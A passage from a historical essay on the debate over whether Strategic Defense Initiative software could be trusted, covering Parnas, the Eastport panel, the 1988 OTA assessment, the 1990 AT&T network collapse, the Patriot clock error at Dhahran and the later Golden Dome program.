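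McCarthy also argued that computer science contains no law limiting how large a reliable program can be. In *Statement on SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), which he drafted in August for several people to sign, he denied that the field gave any basis for asserting "inherent limitations on software reliability". He was right that no theorem ruled out the software, but Parnas had not relied on one, and the Eastport panel, which was on McCarthy's side, also wrote of inflexible limits. McCarthy had more faith in mathematical proof than the panel did. The charge of incompetence was weak against Parnas, who had spent years working on the flight software of a Navy aircraft.

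### The telephone network as evidence

Designers and maintainers of Bell Laboratories' telephone switching systems disagreed with both men. In a letter to Congress quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, they wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, despite rigorous tests, and that even the simplest software upgrade introduced serious errors. They estimated that newly installed software had about one error per thousand lines, which would mean about 10,000 errors in 10 million lines. Their account supports Parnas's reply to Buchsbaum about the network's years of heavy use.

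The network later failed in a way that bears directly on the panel's argument. In mid-December 1989 AT&T loaded new software into all 114 of its main long-distance switches. Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, relayed the company's explanation, which Larry Seese, its director of technology development, had given to the magazine *Telephony*. On the afternoon of 15 January 1990, equipment attached to a switch in New York developed a fault, and the switch began a routine recovery that takes four to six seconds.

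The new software had a flaw in its recovery instructions. When the New York switch sent messages to other switches, some of them shut down to recover as well. As each one came back, it sent out its delayed calls, and the closely spaced messages shut down more switches. According to *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a history of the collapse, the flaw was a one-line mistake that had survived rigorous testing, and the network blocked more than 50 million calls in nine hours. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations* that trouble later spread in a similar way through the networks of Pacific Bell and Bell Atlantic.

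Buchsbaum's comparison looks much weaker after this. Every switch had its own computer, but all of them had the same mistake in the instructions meant to help them recover. Nine hours is also far longer than a nuclear missile attack would last.

The AT&T failure counts rather less against the panel's own design. According to the *New York Times* article *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*, the new software had the switches communicate to find the most efficient routes before processing calls. The panel had warned SDIO against that kind of coordination for the sake of efficiency. About half of long-distance calls also still went through, as Sims (1990) reported in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*.

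### A defense that makes the attacker uncertain

The Eastport Study Group had a more modest aim than shielding cities, for which a defense that lost half its effectiveness would be a disaster. It expected a defense deployed in the 1990s only to stop enough warheads to make the success of a Soviet attack uncertain, not to be "near-perfect." It thought a defense built between 2000 and 2010 might be good enough that no Soviet planner could feel reasonably assured of success. By 1988 SDIO had officially adopted a similar aim for the first phase of the defense. McCarthy had noted in July 1985 that deterrence did not require perfection. He also pointed out that the Soviet devices for getting past the defense would depend on programs that were hard to debug.

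With this aim, whether Americans can trust the software matters less than whether a Soviet planner can count on its failing. A one-in-ten chance of total failure would be intolerable for a country that had given up its own missiles, but it would hardly encourage an attack unless the attacker had found out how to trigger the flaw. So the panel could have been right that the defense was worth building even if Parnas was right that nobody could trust it. In that case, the United States would have to keep its nuclear missiles. The panel allowed for this when it wrote that the country would no longer need to depend *solely* on the threat of retaliation.

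## The 1988 congressional assessment and the later record

Congress wanted an assessment from outside the Pentagon, so in its spending law for fiscal year 1986 it told the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to judge whether SDI was technically feasible and could survive an attack. In an accompanying report, legislators required the study to cover the software.

OTA put both Parnas and Seitz on its 18-member advisory panel. Another member, Victor Vyssotsky, had been responsible for the software of SAFEGUARD, an earlier American missile defense meant to protect the sites needed for a retaliatory strike. In January 1987 OTA held a software workshop with people who had built SAFEGUARD, telephone switches and other large systems. The participants agreed unanimously that nobody should start developing the software without a clear statement of what the defense had to do. OTA alone was responsible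 for the conclusions, so they did not bind Parnas or Seitz.

OTA delivered a classified report in August 1987 and published an unclassified version in May 1988. SDIO had helped revise the text until both organizations thought it contained no secrets, but the Defense Department still withheld the last three chapters, which covered Soviet countermeasures and attacks on the defense itself. The software argument partly depended on these subjects. OTA complained that the decision "stifles rational public debate".

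### OTA's answers to the disputed questions

Both sides accepted that software this large would contain errors. They disagreed about whether it could be trusted before actual use, whether any existing system was a fair comparison, and whether simulation was an adequate substitute for battle. OTA's conclusions were closer to Parnas's on all three points.

OTA wrote that people do not trust complex software to be reasonably free of catastrophic failures until they have used it extensively and corrected the errors they find. It knew of no highly reliable way to show that missile-defense software would work the first time. It defined a catastrophic failure as a fall in performance to 10 percent or less of what was expected, so a defense designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. OTA admitted that the 10 percent figure was arbitrary.

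OTA also found no adequate model for developing the software. American programmers had experience only with terminal defenses. A boost-phase defense would add technologies that nobody had tried in battle, and a midcourse defense would probably make the software more complex than any in existence.

Engineers usually check a simulator by comparing its predictions with real events. OTA thought this would be especially hard for the atmospheric effects of many nuclear explosions, or for countermeasures that the Soviets had not yet revealed. Even SAFEGUARD's live tests, at the Kwajalein missile range in the Pacific, had used only one or two missiles at a time. Simulation could still expose undependable software if it failed repeatedly, while repeated successes would give some confidence, though nobody could say how much.

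Even after the software passed its tests, programmers might have to change and retest it whenever the Soviets changed their missiles or decoys, so Moscow would partly control the pace of the work. Large programs also tend to reach a point where each correction introduces more errors than it removes. OTA therefore raised the possibility that the software would never pass realistic peacetime tests.

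### Why OTA set error counts aside

A count of errors does not distinguish a misspelled message from a mistake that shuts down the whole defense. Parnas called error statistics "excellent diversions" and said that what mattered was whether the software worked acceptably when its customers first used it. OTA agreed that error rates were not the real issue.

Engineers often measure the reliability of hardware by the mean time between failures. This works well for parts that fail at random and are quick to replace. Software fails when it receives a particular input while in a particular internal state, and once programmers have corrected it, the old failure record no longer describes the new version. An average also does not show when failures happen. A defense that failed for one hour in ten years would have an excellent record, but it would be worthless if that hour came during the attack.

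OTA preferred to ask about trustworthiness. It used a definition that Parnas had suggested in a 1986 lecture, in which trustworthiness is confidence that the probability of a catastrophic flaw is acceptably low. Testers might, for example, try to show that the chance of such a flaw remaining was less than 1 in 1,000 by testing a random sample of the possible inputs and internal states.

They would need a sample because testing everything is hopeless even for a pocket calculator. OTA borrowed an example from John Shore, another member of its advisory panel. At one test a second, checking every addition of two 8-digit numbers would take about 1.3 billion years. The figure appears to include negative numbers, which gives about 200 million possible values for each of the two numbers:

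(2 × 10⁸)² = 4 × 10¹⁶ additions, or about 1.3 × 10⁹ years.

People trust calculators anyway, so the example does not by itself count against SDI. A calculation that OTA did not make shows how much sampling can achieve. Suppose testers could draw simulated battles at random from all the battles that might occur. If the software got through 3,000 of them without a catastrophic failure, the testers could be 95 percent confident that its chance of failing catastrophically in the next one was below 1 in 1,000, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A computer could run 3,000 simulations, but to draw a fair sample, the testers would have to know what the Soviets might do. OTA pointed out that the method requires a good understanding of the threat and the countermeasures.

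### Seven marks of a dependable system

Since nobody could measure trustworthiness directly, OTA listed seven characteristics that lead people to trust large systems. It then scored SDI, SAFEGUARD and the telephone network on each:

| Characteristic | SDI | SAFEGUARD | Telephone network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long use and abuse | No | No | Yes |
| Surroundings that designers can predict | No | No | Yes |
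| Failures that cost users little | No | No | Yes |
| Requirements that seldom change | No | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier systems that engineers understood well | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simplicity of design | Unknown | ? | Yes |
| Discipline in development | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

"Abuse" here means use in conditions worse than normal. A trusted system survives it, as the telephone network does when far too many people call at once. SAFEGUARD scored well on predecessors because it descended, through a series of missile defenses, from the anti-aircraft gun directors of the Second World War. One of these, the M-9, eventually achieved a 90 percent success rate against German V-1 flying bombs. Each new system had typically changed only one or two components of the last. The late layers of an SDI defense could build on this experience, but the boost-phase layer could not.

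The table is good evidence against Solomon Buchsbaum's comparison with the telephone network, because most of the reasons for trusting the network did not apply to SDI, but it does not prove that SDI would fail. OTA included no system known to be undependable, so the table does not show that such systems lack these characteristics. SAFEGUARD was never used in battle, so nobody knows whether its mixed score was good enough. The telephone network scored seven out of seven but still broke down for nine hours in January 1990.

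The Eastport panel's proposals apply mainly to the row for simple design, which OTA left open because no design existed yet. Loosely coordinated battle groups might also have made some failures less serious, but the proposals could not have made the enemy predictable or given the software years of real use.

### A "significant probability" of failure

In Finding 7, its main conclusion about software, OTA judged that there would be "a significant probability (i.e., one large enough to take seriously)" that the defense would "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first, and presumably only, time the country used it in a real war. OTA based this judgment on experience with other large software systems and did not calculate a probability. It thought software engineering was improving too slowly to change this much in the foreseeable future.

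The wording was disputed even before the report came out. In April 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, relaying a *Washington Post* story, said the defense "likely would" fail catastrophically. OTA's director, John Gibbons, and the head of SDIO, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, replied in a joint letter to the *Post* that a significant probability was not the same as a likelihood. Kim Holmes of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, quoted the letter that July in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), but then claimed that OTA had really called the chances of failure "remote". OTA thought the chance was high enough to worry about but did not say whether it was above or below one half, so its finding supports neither reading.

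OTA did not rule out the defense. It said a president and Congress might decide to trust software that had passed every available peacetime test, because the Soviets could not be sure it would fail. If deterrence held, nobody would ever learn whether the software worked in battle. For a first-phase defense that stopped only a modest fraction of the warheads, the risk might seem acceptable. But OTA did not think the United States would want to base a major change in nuclear strategy on software in which it had little confidence. Its assessment was therefore compatible with the Eastport panel's modest aim but gave little support to Reagan's larger one.

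The 1988 assessment also criticized SDIO's spending. By June 1987 SDIO had spent or planned to spend about $276 million on battle management. Roughly $78 million of this was for simulations and simulation technology, and only $2.5 million, or about 1 percent, was for developing better ways to produce dependable software.

### The replies

SDIO officials answered that the software problems were manageable and adequate testing was possible. They pointed out that the military had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship-defense system without complete system tests. The Minuteman example repeated the Eastport panel's strike-force argument, but peacetime tests are much more realistic for an attacking missile than for a defense. Aegis was a weaker precedent. OTA noted that the Navy had so far used it only in tests and simulations, and that its success was "not yet fully determined".

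In May 1989 the Heritage Foundation published a longer rebuttal by Robert Jarrell, a defense consultant. He objected that critics had judged a centralized system that nobody needed to build. SDIO expected a decentralized defense to need 20 to 40 million lines of code, only 4 to 6 million of them for battle management. Private estimates for Brilliant Pebbles, the plan for thousands of small independent interceptors, came to 700,000 lines. Jarrell was right that OTA had no finished design to assess, as OTA had said. But OTA had considered satellites that worked largely on their own, and counted their software among the hardest parts of a first-phase defense.

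Jarrell's best example was Delta 180, a September 1986 experiment in which SDIO tracked a rocket in space and destroyed it by collision. Programmers wrote about a million lines of code in six months, and it "worked perfectly the first time". That disproves the blanket claim that no program ever works perfectly the first time. It is much weaker evidence that software would work in a battle, because SDIO planned the experiment itself and had only one target to hit.

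He also argued that simulation would be a realistic test because a program cannot distinguish simulated inputs from real ones. That does not answer Smith's objection that the simulated attack might be wrong. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, later found this weakness in ordinary military projects. Its report *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* lists testing against inaccurate models among the recurring problems. The report's leading example of delay is a computer upgrade, expected to be eight years late, at Cheyenne Mountain, the air-defense headquarters that Jarrell had cited as proof that very large systems work.

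Some of the software developers whose views OTA reported were unsure who was right. They thought the software was worth attempting, provided the government was prepared to abandon it if nobody could show that it was trustworthy. They wanted to start with the defenses that engineers understood best, add to them in phases, and test realistically at each stage. Meanwhile, the country would have to keep other options open, which could be expensive. The plan would work well if the software failed its tests, but if it passed them all, officials would still have to decide whether the tests were realistic enough, which would reopen the original dispute.

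### The end of SDI

The United States never deployed the defense. In September 1993 Abrahamson and Henry Cooper, two former directors of SDIO, published an article on what the country had gained from a $30 billion investment. The National Institute for Public Policy reprinted the article in *From the Archive* (2023).

Software was at most one reason for the outcome. Scribner wrote in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* that Congress had noticed the program's "declining technical credibility" but was also angry about the administration's new interpretation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. Congress cut the 1987 budget request from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. Cost was an obstacle inside the government too. Linhard, in *Electronic Message From Robert Linhard of the National Security Council Staff*, put the first phase at $120 billion, about half of it for 300 satellites carrying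 ten interceptors each. He said the price had made "Frank choke", evidently meaning Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense. The defense was designed against the Soviet Union, which broke up at the end of 1991.

So the cancellation does not show that Parnas was right. Nobody finished the software, and nobody tried it in battle.

### The clock error at Dhahran

A much smaller missile defense, the Patriot, was used in combat during the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an error in the battery's tracking calculation grew the longer the system ran, and it had been running for over 100 hours.

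The computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer used a slightly inaccurate value. bad.technology's *Patriot Missile Floating-Point Bug Misses Incoming Scud, 28 US Soldiers Killed* puts the error at about 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ seconds per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the clock was wrong by about a third of a second. That shifted the area where the radar looked for the Scud by 687 meters.

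The Army had never used the Patriot against Scuds before this war and had not expected it to run continuously for so long. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed some loss of accuracy after the system had run for eight hours. Programmers corrected the software, but GAO reported that the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The case closely fits two of Parnas's arguments. The programmers had relied on an assumption about how soldiers would use the system, and real use proved it wrong. Correcting software in the field also takes time. The Army had two weeks to correct this error and was still a day late, and a nuclear missile war would leave far less time. But peacetime testing could have caught the error, since running a battery for 100 hours and checking its clock would have revealed it. The error caused one battery to miss one missile, which is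 little evidence about whether a whole defense would collapse.

### Later interceptors and Golden Dome

After SDI, the United States worked on defenses against a few missiles from a smaller country, or an accidental launch by Russia or China. Bowyer quotes a tally from around 2001 of attempts in several programs to destroy a target by direct collision. Six of 20 attempts over 15 years had hit, including only three of the 13 made in the last five years.

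These misses are not evidence for Parnas, whose argument was not about whether one interceptor could hit one target. It matters more to his claims that no test had used a seriously evasive target, with decoys or maneuvers, or used a real battle management system to combine data from many sensors.

A dispute over software from the contractor TRW was closer to the argument of the 1980s. Nira Schwartz alleged that the company knew its programs were much worse at telling warheads from decoys than it had reported. A Pentagon criminal investigator supported her. A review team found the programs "well designed" and said they worked properly, provided the Pentagon was right about the warheads and decoys an enemy would use. Bowyer recognized this condition as the weakness Parnas had pointed to more than fifteen years earlier.

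Bowyer also noticed that most people who accept Parnas's argument about a massive Soviet attack still think a defense against a handful of warheads might be possible. He suggested that they have in mind a system with a large margin of safety, which is much easier to build against a small attack. Such a margin covers independent misses, but not a software flaw that all the interceptors share.

President Donald Trump announced the current American national missile defense program, Golden Dome, in May 2025. It has brought back the idea of interceptors in orbit. In August 2026 several companies were working on prototypes for the Space Force, which planned flight demonstrations for 2027 (Jamison, 2026, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*). The command-and-control system was also still in development (Aviation Week, *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden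 Dome Command And Control*). That November Golden Dome's deputy director said that work was continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

Golden Dome's managers have paid attention to software early. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported Lieutenant General Brian Gibson as saying that the first large-scale tests "were designed to validate software" and new links between sensors and weapons. The Eastport panel had criticized SDI's contractors for leaving the software until last. Such tests can show that the parts communicate, but not how the software would cope with an enemy's unfamiliar decoys.

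### Later uses of the argument

In his course on the dispute, Bowyer had students compare SDI with a chess program, the telephone network, the space shuttle, a nuclear power plant and a fighter jet, using six properties that make software hard to design and test. These included an intelligent adversary and starting conditions that the adversary controls. Only SDI had all six, and the fighter jet came closest. This is not very surprising, because the list describes SDI's difficulties, but the comparison shows why success with any one of the other systems would not settle the question. Jon Jacky recalled his *Atlantic* article in his 2023 case against artificial intelligence in weapons.

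The argument is also connected to research on software safety, in which Nancy Leveson was a pioneer. OTA cited a 1983 paper of hers as one of the first on the subject and distinguished safety from reliability. A reliable system does its job, while a safe one avoids causing accidents whether or not it does its job. An unsafe missile defense might, for example, destroy a space shuttle by mistake. In *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, the column that egdaylight linked to Smith's paper, Leveson also wrote that there are no complete mathematical models of complex physical systems. The blogger reads her as preferring to keep a person in control.
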